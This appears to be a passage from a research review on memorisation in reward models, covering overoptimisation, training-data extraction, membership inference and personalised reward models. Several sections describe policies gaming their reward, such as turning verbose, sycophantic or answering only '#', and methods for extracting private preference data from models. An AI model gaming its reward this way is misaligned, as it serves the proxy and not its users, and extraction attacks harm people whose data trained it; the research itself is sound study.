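Overoptimisation by itself is weak evidence of memorisation, because a policy can exploit any error in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model could have learned this general rule without storing any individual label. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

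To isolate the effect of memorisation, researchers would need reward models that differ only in how much they have memorised their labels. They would then train a policy against each one and have an independent judge compare the policies. Several experiments meet some of these conditions.

#### Random labels from a known reward

The closest study is by Zhu and colleagues, who continued the experiment with randomly drawn labels described earlier. They trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the resulting reward models and measured its true reward with the 6-billion-parameter model that had supplied the labels.

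Each reward model came from the point in training where its loss on held-out pairs was lowest, before overfitting became visible. True reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps of policy training. When the reward models were instead trained on gradually softened labels, which discourage a model from fitting each label completely, true reward kept growing.

Both methods used the same data and networks, so this is fairly good evidence that fitting individual labels too closely can harm a policy. It isn't conclusive, because softer labels also produce smaller score gaps, which alone would make the policy change more slowly. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to random variation in the labels but accept that bias may contribute.

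#### Reversing a quarter of the labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, trained much smaller reward models on the data for five epochs, and used these to guide a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

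Random reversals don't favour any particular kind of response. A response that would originally win a share p of its comparisons wins 0.25 + 0.5p after the reversals, which is above half whenever p is. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore still rank the responses correctly, with smaller gaps between their scores, so any damage to the ranking must come from having a limited number of labels.

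The reversed labels made overoptimisation easier to see. Coste and colleagues used them because overoptimisation had been difficult to observe in best-of-n sampling, even when they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses. When they trained the policy by reinforcement learning against a single reward model, a penalty prevented overoptimisation only if they raised its weight, β, to 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The example above has the same trade-off between preventing overoptimisation and improving the policy.

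They also trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. When the policy maximised the average of the five scores, it moved towards responses that the models scored differently. With reversed labels, the variance between the models' scores started much higher and grew about 2.5 times during training. This fits the idea that training moves a policy towards accidental errors in the reward. But all five models had seen the same wrong labels, so the variance doesn't measure how many of those labels they had memorised. Wrong labels also make general rules harder to learn, which would weaken even a reward model that memorised nothing.

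Validation loss did not predict which of five reward models trained on unaltered labels would lead to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. The model with the highest loss did not, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, and five models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss could end up with a worse policy.

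#### More recent experiments

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tested the same link with larger policies. They reversed some labels in a safety dataset and trained small networks to predict, from the internal representations of an existing reward model, whether a response was good or bad. Some networks learned from every label, while others used a new method that ignores labels that conflict with those of similar responses.

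The researchers then trained policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, and another language model judged their safety on three benchmarks. In all six comparisons, the policy guided by a reward model trained in the ordinary way scored lower for safety than the one guided by a reward model trained with the new method. The gaps ranged from 0.012 to 0.051, and most of the scores were well above 0.6.

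Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised errors, but they compare methods for handling wrong labels and don't measure memorisation. They also didn't train a policy from the original labels for comparison, so their results can't show how much harm the reversed labels did. They support their explanation with a theorem that the expected loss averages the losses on correct and incorrect labels, weighted by the error rate. But minimising that expected loss still favours the correct label as long as fewer than half of the labels for a response are wrong. Memorisation arises because real datasets are finite, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

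A reward model can learn general rules even when many of its labels are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, fell only from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of its training labels were random. Accuracy fell less on safety than on reasoning and difficult chat comparisons. But a policy may still find the responses that such a model gets badly wrong.

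Real labelling errors are also less evenly spread than random reversals. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) points out that preference noise is often asymmetric. If tired annotators tend to mistake length for quality, their errors will favour longer responses. A reward model can learn this false general rule, and a policy can exploit it, without any memorisation.

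### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to questions, then used them to train policies based on T5, an older family of small language models. They suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted.

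That explanation is doubtful because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on test sets, where memorising training labels should normally lower it. The most accurate reward model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the most. Reward models also judged the finished policies. These judges had accuracies between about 70% and 78%, roughly the same as the best models under test, so some policies may have scored well by exploiting the judges' mistakes.

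Another possible explanation is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but scores them almost equally gives the policy little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that variation in scores matters as well as accuracy. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation only partly, because the reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable scores for relevance and completeness but less variable scores for factuality.

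Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with 17 reward models and a policy of 8 billion parameters, and found no clear sign that more accurate reward models produced worse policies. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised this average to similar levels, close to the 60.3 of a comparable policy trained by DPO. Several of these reward models had trained for more than one epoch, and the researchers concluded that this doesn't inherently harm the policy.

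This counts somewhat against the idea that memorisation ruins policies, but the researchers reported the best intermediate version of each policy, so any later decline would not appear in the results. Performance fell much more when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. It also fell when the reward model had trained on prompts from a different source than the policy's. If memorised labels did serious damage on familiar prompts, one would expect a change of prompts to help.

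### Where verbosity and flattery come from

Critics often describe chat models as long-winded and flattering. Verhoeven and colleagues list both traits among the signs that policies are exploiting overfitted reward models, and suggest that memorised shortcuts may be a cause. A simpler explanation is that annotators prefer such answers on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistaking length for helpfulness among the common errors in preference data. Some of the preference for length may not be an error, since longer answers often contain more information.

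Even a slight preference for longer answers could make a policy very verbose. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time. A perfectly calibrated reward model would score the longer answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If half of the starting policy's answers were long, the optimal policy at λ = 20 would write long answers about 98% of the time. This can happen without memorised labels or careless annotators.

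For length, the evidence mostly supports the simpler explanation. The PRISM reward models were better at predicting the choices of people outside their training data when those people chose the longer reply, so the rule had generalised. Verhoeven and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features. The resulting policies, which can't have depended on memorised labels, were often almost as good.

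Extreme verbosity needs a further explanation, because annotators don't like endless repetition. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a policy trained against a single reward model answered a question about the airport nearest to Seattle by repeating that it was a major hub for airlines. The researchers think the reward model had learned to favour length regardless of content. The reward model may have taken a rule that worked for ordinary answers and applied it to text unlike anything in its training data.

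Memorisation could still make the problem worse. In the invented example above, the reward model already gave longer answers a bonus of 0.62 before it stored any exceptions, and storing them raised the bonus to 1.03. One could test this effect by training one policy against a reward model saved after one epoch and another against the same model saved after three, with the scores rescaled to the same spread. If memorised exceptions matter, the policy trained against the three-epoch version should write longer answers.

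There is less reason to blame memorisation for flattery, since sycophancy had little effect on CM in either dataset. The PRISM reward models predicted that people prefer validation, and this held up on unseen pairs, as it should if people really have that preference. Their default was to score replies that accept the user's framing lower, so a policy that exploited it would question the framing more often.

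The small average effects don't rule out a larger effect on the policy. As with the hymns, a false reward for a rare kind of reply could affect a policy much more than it affects average accuracy.

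## Whether the text of preference data can be recovered from the trained model

Pappu and colleagues note that large providers often collect preference data continuously from their users. Such data often contains text that its writers wouldn't want strangers to read. A policy could in principle leak this text, but the harms in the previous section don't depend on that. A reward model can fit every label in its training set and push a policy towards long answers without the policy repeating a sentence from a preference pair.

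During reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from the scores of its own responses and doesn't see the chosen and rejected ones. In the simplest version, training follows the gradient

E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

where E is the average over responses y that the policy itself writes for prompt x. Suppose the policy has a probability of 10⁻¹² of writing a particular response from the preference data. If it writes a million responses during training, the chance that this response is ever among them is about one in a million. Even an enormous score for the response would then almost certainly have no effect, because the reward model would never get to score it. The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section ignores this limit, since it assumes that training runs to its optimum.

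The text could still be recovered if the reward model gave higher rewards to partial copies of a memorised response. The policy might then approach that response in small steps as its reward increased.

### An experiment with invented file paths

To test for leaks, Pappu and colleagues had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python programs for tasks such as encrypting a message. The programs use a fictitious library called "legitimate_crypto", so they couldn't have been in a model's pretraining data.

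In 2,992 of the programs, one line opens a file. The researchers replaced the file path in 1,489 of these with one of 100 invented paths that contain a person's name, such as "/MyDownloads/MedicalRecords/ChristopherGarcia", and labelled the results as good. They left the other 1,503 paths unchanged and labelled them as bad. A reward model trained on these labels should favour private-looking paths and so reward the policy for producing them. In each of the remaining 3,562 programs, which they call full examples, they chose a random line as the target and labelled it as good.

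They then trained two models derived from Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. One learned to predict the text of the programs directly. The other, the policy, received the surrounding code as a prompt and wrote its own completion, which a separate reward model scored. The reward model was trained on the target lines and paths, but the policy was not.

In the test, each model completed the training prompts by choosing the most probable token at every step. Under the counterfactual definition described earlier, the researchers counted a completion as memorised if its normalised edit distance from the target was at most 0.1 (one edit per ten units of length) and the control model's completion was further from the target. The control was a version of Gemini Nano-1 trained on other Python code. The researchers excluded targets that were shorter than 10 tokens or closely resembled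 something in the prompt.

The table also includes results for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the policy directly on preference data without a reward model.

| How the targets entered training | Model tested | Full examples memorised | File paths memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model only, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
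| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Pappu and colleagues attribute the low figures for reinforcement learning to how little information a reward contains. Direct fine-tuning trains the model to predict every token of the target, while a reward is one number for a whole completion.

The penalty for departing from the starting policy might also have prevented leaks, so the researchers weakened it. The policy then answered every prompt with "#", the character that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the full examples, all of which had good labels, so the reward model had probably learned to reward comments. The policy had exploited this general rule instead of recovering stored text.

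They removed this rule by training another reward model on the file-path programs alone. They kept the penalty weak and continued reinforcement learning for 177 epochs, but found no clear case of memorisation. Because they had assigned the 100 paths at random, a policy that produced the same one every time would have matched about 1% of the programs, but the policy apparently never converged on any of them.

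### How far the result reaches

In the experiment, the reward model trained on the file-path programs scored the good ones high and the bad ones low, while a reward model that hadn't trained on them scored both groups about the same. This doesn't show that the first model had memorised individual labels, because one rule, that paths containing a person's name are good, would be enough to separate the groups. That model also learned from single completions labelled good or bad, not from preference pairs. A reward model that had memorised individual labels would probably also leak little text, because the policy would still have to write the text before the reward model could reward it.

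Differences in training settings may exaggerate the contrast with direct fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ran for 18 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005 to 0.01, while reinforcement learning ran for about 11 epochs at 0.000003, well over a thousand times lower. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a model fine-tuned at a lower rate or for fewer epochs might have memorised fewer targets.

All the figures for full examples may also be somewhat too high because the control model had not trained on any of the 6,554 programs. Many of the programs resemble each other and begin with the same comment about importing the library, so a model trained on every program except the one being tested could probably still reproduce some of the targets.

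Pappu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement-learning test with a larger reward model and a larger policy, Gemini Pro. They used the same programs as well as a public code dataset and the conversations in HH-RLHF. Very few examples from the reward model's data showed signs of memorisation in any of these tests, so the result doesn't seem limited to small models or to code.

### Other ways for the text to reach the policy

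A developer may use the same preference data at several stages of training. If the policy is first trained directly on the text of the chosen responses by supervised fine-tuning, later reinforcement learning may not erase what it has memorised.

Pappu and colleagues tested this with a policy that had memorised 319 full examples before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it still reproduced 43% to 47% of them, which their abstract slightly overstates as most of the examples. The strength of the penalty made little difference to this rate, but it mattered much more for file paths. The policy reproduced the private paths in 54.8% of completions before reinforcement learning. The rate stayed the same with a penalty weight of 0.5, but fell to 46.8% with 0.1 and to 12.6% with 0.005. A strong penalty helps to prevent overoptimisation, but it can also preserve private text from an earlier stage.

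Reinforcement learning can even make previously memorised text easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained models on factual questions that contained no personal information in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. Verbatim recall of email addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 had already memorised rose from 0.155 to 0.370. One possible reason this differs from the file-path result is that rewarding the model for recalling facts may have strengthened its recall in general, while a reward for good code does not encourage recall.

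Reinforcement learning also exposes the policy to the prompts. To test whether it memorises them, Pappu and colleagues gave it 50 tokens of a training prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. It did so for fewer than 0.5% of prompts after 70 epochs, and the share stayed below 1% for Gemini Pro. In a shorter comparison, a tenfold increase in the learning rate nearly doubled the share. These figures are low, but prompts may be the most private part of preference data, since users write them and chat models write the responses.

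### Why direct preference training exposes the text

IPO belongs to the same family as direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with a quantity calculated from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref is the model before preference training. The score of a response is now a measure of how much more probable the response has become, so the policy can widen the score gap only by changing the probabilities of the two texts. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

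∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x)

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the chosen response. It acts on every token of that response, even if the policy would never have generated it.

IPO changes the probabilities in the same way but uses a different loss, (h − 1/(2τ))², where h is the difference between the two log ratios and τ is a setting. This loss pushes h towards 1/(2τ) instead of letting it grow without limit. The IPO models still memorised about as many full examples as the directly fine-tuned models did.

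IPO's target gap may help to explain why models trained with it memorised so few file paths, which the paper leaves unexplained. Suppose the target gap is 5. IPO reaches it once the chosen text has become about 150 times more probable relative to the rejected text. If a private path starts with a probability of 10⁻¹², a 150-fold increase still leaves it far from being the model's most probable output. An ordinary line of code that already has a fairly high probability needs a much smaller increase. Direct fine-tuning has no such stopping point and keeps pushing the probability of the target text towards 1.

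The comparison between IPO and reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers used Gemma for IPO and Gemini for reinforcement learning. The control for IPO was the original Gemma model, without any extra training on code. The large gap in full examples is what one would expect from the two training methods, but some of it may come from these differences in models and controls.

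### Extracting data from open chat models

Edit distance can miss a copy that changes a few details. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies with a different measure. Chat models learn special markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins. Developers usually introduce these markers only after pretraining, so a model associates them with the later training data. The researchers gave a model only the markers that open a conversation, and it generated a user's question and an answer. They then searched the training data for the closest match.

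Researchers began by testing OLMo 2 13B, which has a public set of 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. In one case the model reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The string similarity was 0.70, below the 0.9 threshold for a near copy. They also used an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. By this measure the similarity was 0.99, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

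Some of the additional matches may not be memorised in the counterfactual sense. One generated problem is about a girl who is 54 inches tall and has a brother, while the girl in the closest training example is 55 inches tall and has a sister. A model that had learned this type of problem from other examples might write something similar, and Barbero and colleagues had no control model to rule this out. The distinction hardly matters to a competitor who wants to reuse the data. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it was clearly worse at following instructions.

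#### Questions from reinforcement learning

They also studied Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. Among 100,000 outputs, they found training questions repeated word for word, followed by reasoning and the correct answer. They don't report how often this happened overall.

They then compared the probabilities of the 142,770 training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many had risen, in some cases from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A question with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ should appear about once in 100 billion outputs, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ about once in 100,000.

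This is surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers and never asks it to write the questions. Barbero and colleagues don't know the mechanism, but they offer a speculative account of how training on an answer A could make its question Q more probable:

Δ log π(Q) ≈ η · ∇ log π(A|Q) · ∇ log π(Q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update that makes the answer more likely also makes the question more likely. The same kind of overlap spread the false reward for hymns in the earlier example. Some of the increase could also come from the model giving this style of question a higher probability in general, since the experiment didn't measure the probabilities of similar questions outside the training set.

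#### What this means for the earlier result

The 0.9% figure from Pappu and colleagues may be too low, because their test would miss a line that the policy had reworded. But the factor of ten can't be applied directly to this figure, because it comes from supervised data and a different way of prompting. Applying it to direct fine-tuning would raise 17.6% to 176%, which is impossible. String matching is also the better measure for a private file path, which reveals little unless the name is right.

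The repeated questions are also consistent with the low rate for prompts, because a rate of 0.5% across 142,770 questions would still leave about 700 for an attacker to find. Barbero and colleagues therefore give a good reason to worry about prompts that developers reuse in reinforcement learning, including prompts from preference data.

The experiments on Open-Reasoner-Zero and OLMo 2 did not test text that only a reward model had trained on. Open-Reasoner-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, and the policy itself had seen all the questions. OLMo 2 also trained on about 378,000 examples with DPO, but the extraction experiment focused on its supervised data. The evidence that a reward model passes on very little text still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

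### Finding out whether a pair was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a piece of text tries to determine whether a model was trained on it. This can harm someone even if the model never reproduces their words, for example by revealing that they took part in a study about a medical condition.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested this attack on preference data. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. They applied both to the same starting models, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between IPO and reinforcement learning. For each preference pair, they calculated

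Δρ = π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) − π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)

A high value means that preference training has favoured the chosen response over the rejected one, which suggests that the pair was in the training data. The attacker needs the probabilities from the trained policy and from a reference model, ideally the one the policy was trained from. Getting both is realistic for open models but much harder for commercial ones.

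The attack's score is the probability that it gives a random training pair a higher value than a random unseen pair, so guessing would score 0.5. With Mistral-7B and questions from Stack Exchange, the attack scored 0.93 against DPO and 0.52 against PPO. The PPO policy had better privacy and also earned a higher average reward than the DPO policy.

DPO-trained models did not always reveal their training pairs. On film reviews, where the preferred response was simply the more positive one, the attack on Mistral-7B scored only 0.56. Within the first fifth of an epoch, the DPO model had learned to pick the preferred response over 90% of the time, so it could handle unseen pairs almost as well as training pairs. In the terms used earlier, TG was high, which limited how large CM could be. The task was harder for small GPT-2 models, and the attack on the smallest scored 0.77.

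Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO overfits preference data more than PPO does. They mostly compare upper limits on each method's error. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

An attacker might instead know both responses and try to find out which one the person chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests this attack. Many labels are easy to guess without the training data, so the paper compares the attack's success on training pairs with its success on unseen pairs, much as CM compares TM with TG. When the model was trained with ordinary DPO, the attack was clearly more successful on training pairs.

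### What a reward model could reveal about annotators

These attacks target policies. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) extends membership testing to policies trained with rewards that come from checking answers. A reward model may be a better target for someone who wants the labels, because its scores show directly which response it rates higher.

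The reward model in the earlier example ranks 90% of its training pairs and 65% of unseen pairs as labelled. An attacker who has both responses in a training pair could therefore guess the person's choice from the scores and be right 90% of the time. The 25 points above the 65% for unseen pairs come from memorisation. In the pair about grief, the label might suggest whether the person is religious.

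Membership is harder to infer from one pair. If the attacker knows a person's choice and guesses that the pair was in training only when the model agrees with that choice, the attacker will be right about 90% of training pairs and 35% of unseen ones, or 62.5% overall if there are equal numbers of each.

The attack becomes much stronger if the attacker knows many of the person's choices. For a typical PRISM user with 41 pairs, the model would score the user's preferred response higher in about 37 pairs if the user had been in the training data, and in about 27 if not. If the pairs were independent, this difference would be more than three standard deviations. Pairs from the same ranking depend on each other, so a real attack would be less reliable. Even so, removing names from a dataset may not hide who contributed to it.

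Verhoeven and colleagues measured CM values, which are the kind of difference that an attack on their reward models would exploit, but they did not try such an attack. The risk depends on whether an attacker has access to the reward model. Many developers keep their reward models private, while others publish them. An attacker who could only talk to the policy would have to work from whatever effect the reward model's scores had on it.

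A published reward model might contain the text of its preference data as well as the labels. Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the chosen responses before training them to score, and a network can memorise passages during this fine-tuning. Someone with the finished weights could try to restore the layer that produces tokens and run an ordinary extraction test. The later training might have damaged any memorised text, but the lack of a token layer doesn't prove that the text is gone.

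## How memorisation affects accuracy for new users

How much memorisation affects a reward model's accuracy on new choices depends on who makes them. Three tests of accuracy measure different things:

- new pairs from people whose other choices were in the training data
- pairs from new people, recruited in the same way as the training group
- pairs from a new population, such as people in another country

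When a reward model judges new pairs from people in its training data, it can use both its general rules and anything it has stored about those people. Only the general rules help with new people, and only those that also hold outside the original group help with a new population.

Verhoeven and colleagues tested their models on new people from the same recruitment as the training group. The two or three points of accuracy that the models lost with extra training epochs were therefore measured on people much like those in the training group.

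### Splitting by pair or by person

Suppose a PRISM participant ends every message with "cheers" and always chooses the shorter reply, although most people prefer the longer one. If researchers split the data by pair, perhaps 32 of her 40 pairs go into the training set and eight into the test set. The reward model can learn that "cheers" goes with short replies and predict the eight test pairs well. TM might be 0.95 and TG 0.90, so CM would be only 0.05. The model seems to have memorised very little, but it has learned one person's preference and may wrongly apply it to anyone else who writes "cheers". If the researchers hold out all 40 pairs, TG might drop to 0.30, which would raise CM to 0.65.

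Splitting by pair can also leak the labels. Suppose five of the six pairs from one ranking of four replies are in training and the sixth is in the test set. If the training pairs show that the person ranked A above B and B above C, they also show that A beats C. This works for every held-out pair except neighbours in the ranking, so the training labels determine half of the test labels. The leak would be worse with Community Alignment, because the three pairs from one choice all have the same winner. A model that has memorised the winner of two of them can get the third right without having learned anything about what people like.

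Verhoeven and colleagues avoided both problems by holding out whole users, but this means their CM values mix the effects of the pair and the person. One way to separate these effects is to compare accuracy on new pairs from people in the training data with accuracy on pairs from new people. Studies of personalised reward models report this comparison, usually with a pooled model as a baseline.

### A majority and a minority

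Suppose that 70% of users always prefer long answers and 30% always prefer short ones, and nothing in their prompts shows which group they belong to. A pooled reward model learns the majority's rule and memorises the exceptions. If everyone contributes the same number of pairs, and we count only whether the model ranks each pair correctly, the results are:

| Group | Accuracy in training | Accuracy for new users | CM |
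|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long answers (70%) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Prefers short answers (30%) | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Everyone | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

All the counterfactual memorisation falls on the minority's pairs, but it hasn't lowered accuracy for new users here. A model that stored no exceptions would score 70% both in training and for new users, and no pooled model could score higher for new users. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the higher training accuracy that storing the exceptions produced. Accuracy for new users falls only if the stored exceptions also change how the model scores other replies, as seems to have happened in the later epochs on PRISM and Community Alignment.

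The minority's share of the memorisation also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose the majority, who prefer the long answer, supply 70% of the pairs, and models that haven't seen a pair give the long answer a probability of 0.7. TG is then 0.7 for the majority's pairs and 0.3 for the minority's. If training on a pair raises the probability of its preferred answer to 1, CM is 0.3 for a majority pair and 0.7 for a minority pair. The majority has more pairs, so both groups contribute equally to total CM (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7), but the pairs with the highest CM all come from the minority. This may explain the brief replies that Verhoeven and colleagues found in the high-CM region of PRISM, although labelling mistakes would end up there too.

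### Noise to one model and signal to another

In this example, if a pooled model lowered its scores for long answers to fit the minority's labels, it would make worse predictions for the other 70% of people. Otherwise, it can only store each of those labels as an exception or leave it unfitted, as it would with a labelling mistake.

A personalised model also takes into account who is asking, so the same label is useful to it. Once a new user has chosen one short answer, the model can predict all of that user's later choices.

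Real people are less consistent. Suppose everyone follows their usual preference only 80% of the time. The table shows the best accuracy any model could reach for a new user, given some examples of that user's choices.

| Examples from the new user | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 74% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

With no examples, the best strategy is to always predict the long answer, which gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. With three examples, the best strategy is to predict the length the person chose at least twice. This identifies the person's group correctly about 90% of the time and gives an accuracy of 0.74.

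The 18-point gap between 62% and 80% comes from a lack of information about the person, so a developer couldn't close it by reducing memorisation. The remaining 20% of choices go against the person's own preference, and a personalised model that fits every training label has to memorise them, as a pooled model would.

### How personalised models represent a person

#### A learned vector

A reward model can store a list of numbers for each person, or calculate one from the person's past choices. If training adjusts a separate list for each person, the list can identify that person, and a large enough network could then memorise how they labelled a particular pair of responses. A new person has no list until the model fits or calculates one.

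#### Weights on shared reward functions

Other methods use a small set of reward functions for everybody and give each person their own weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

Here φ_1 to φ_K are the shared functions and w_u1 to w_uK are person u's weights. For instance, one function might reward brevity and another formality. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use just two functions in their method, Meta Reward Modeling.

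A person's two weights can't store many labels. Only the direction of the weights, not their overall size, affects which reply scores higher. Each pair of replies divides the possible directions into those that favour one reply and those that favour the other, so n pairs allow at most 2n different sets of predictions. Nine pairs can be labelled in 512 ways, and the two weights could reproduce at most 18 of them.

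The shared functions can store far more than the personal weights, which hold almost nothing. In *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the shared functions are linear functions of 4,096 features taken from an existing reward model. Such a function can fit any labels on up to 4,096 pairs, as long as the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent. One of the paper's experiments trains on 100 labels from each of 20 people, so the shared functions could store all 2,000 labels.

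Meta Reward Modeling tries to prevent overfitting to a person's few examples. For each training user, it starts from a common set of weights and adjusts them in one step on 10% of the user's pairs. It then uses the loss on the other 90% to improve the starting weights and the shared functions. An adjustment that only fits the first few labels won't lower the loss on the rest. But the other 90% are also training data, and the shared functions can memorise their labels over repeated epochs.

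In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use one network for all users to calculate each person's weights on the shared functions from that person's examples. The network first estimates a range of plausible preferences, which is wider for people with few or inconsistent examples. During training, the method makes smaller updates on pairs where the shared functions give score gaps that differ in size or direction and the person's weights are spread across those functions.

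#### A few examples in the prompt

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe P-GenRM, a language model that writes out its judgment. Its prompt includes three of a user's earlier choices. The model writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then scores each reply against the criteria. It can also generate several sets of criteria and average the scores, or add scores based on the choices of similar users. P-GenRM has no separate parameters for each user, but its weights could still encode an association between a training user's earlier choices and that user's other labels.

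The method in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also has no user-specific parameters. It feeds the chat model's internal representation of a text profile to a small scoring network. That network has between 1 million and 30 million parameters, so it could memorise particular combinations of profile and reply.

### Accuracy for seen and unseen users

In these studies, the model trains on data from "seen" users but not from "unseen" users, who instead supply some examples before the test so that the model can adapt to them. The test pairs for both groups are new. The difference in accuracy between the groups can therefore show whether the model has learned something about its training users that helps it predict their other choices, but not whether it has memorised labels.

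| Dataset and study | Users, seen / unseen | Pairs per user for training or adaptation, seen / unseen | Pooled model, seen / unseen | Personalised model, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | about 640 / 640 | about 3 dialogues each | 64.3% / 64.2% | 65.3% / 65.2% |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 623 / 623 | 9.1 / 9.6 | 60.0% / 60.2% | 62.1% / 61.6% |
| Reddit TLDR, Cai and colleagues | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 67.8% / 67.8% | 69.6% / 69.6% |
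| Reddit TLDR, Lee and colleagues | 20 / 20 | 150 / 50 | 61.5% / 60.4% | 63.3% / 62.4% |
| Reddit TLDR, Xu and colleagues | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 70.7% / 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 19 / 19 | 25 / 12 | 80.3% / 78.1% | 83.0% / 81.0% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated users), Lee and colleagues | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 / 9 | 90.3% / 90.5% | 95.6% / 95.1% |

Stiennon and colleagues collected Reddit TLDR, a set of human judgments on summaries. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chat models. Accuracy levels aren't comparable between studies, partly because Lee and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the others used features from a reward model with 8 billion.

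On PRISM, both pooled models did as well for unseen users as for seen ones, so training on some of a person's choices did not help them predict that person's other choices. If the same is true of the models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained, their CM values for PRISM mostly reflect individual pairs rather than personal traits, as they believed. But they deliberately trained for longer than necessary, whereas Cai and colleagues chose the number of epochs by testing on held-out data, so the latter's pooled model probably memorised less.

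The personalised models also show little sign of having memorised individual users. Their accuracy on seen and unseen real users differs by less than one percentage point on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, where the difference is two points.

Even those two points probably aren't due to memorisation. Xu and colleagues also tested Skywork V2, an existing reward model that they hadn't trained on either group, and it scored 80.3% for the seen group and 76.9% for the unseen group. The people in the unseen group were apparently harder to predict, which could easily happen by chance with 19 people in each group.

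#### When a large gap is real

One method in the study by Lee and colleagues, PReF, does have a large gap between seen and unseen users. PReF is an earlier method that also gives each person weights on shared functions. On PersonalLLM, it scored 94.4% for seen users and 81.1% for unseen ones. The pooled model had no gap on the same data, so the unseen users weren't harder to predict.

PReF had nine pairs from each unseen user, compared with 45 from each seen one, but a lack of information doesn't explain its poor result. The researchers simulated each user by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten. Identifying that one takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), and nine labels can carry up to nine bits. Lee and colleagues' new method reached 95.1% with the same nine pairs, so PReF evidently made poor use of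 them. Its accuracy for new users was lower than the pooled model's 90.5%, which means that personalising the scores had made them worse.

#### Overfitting that the gap misses

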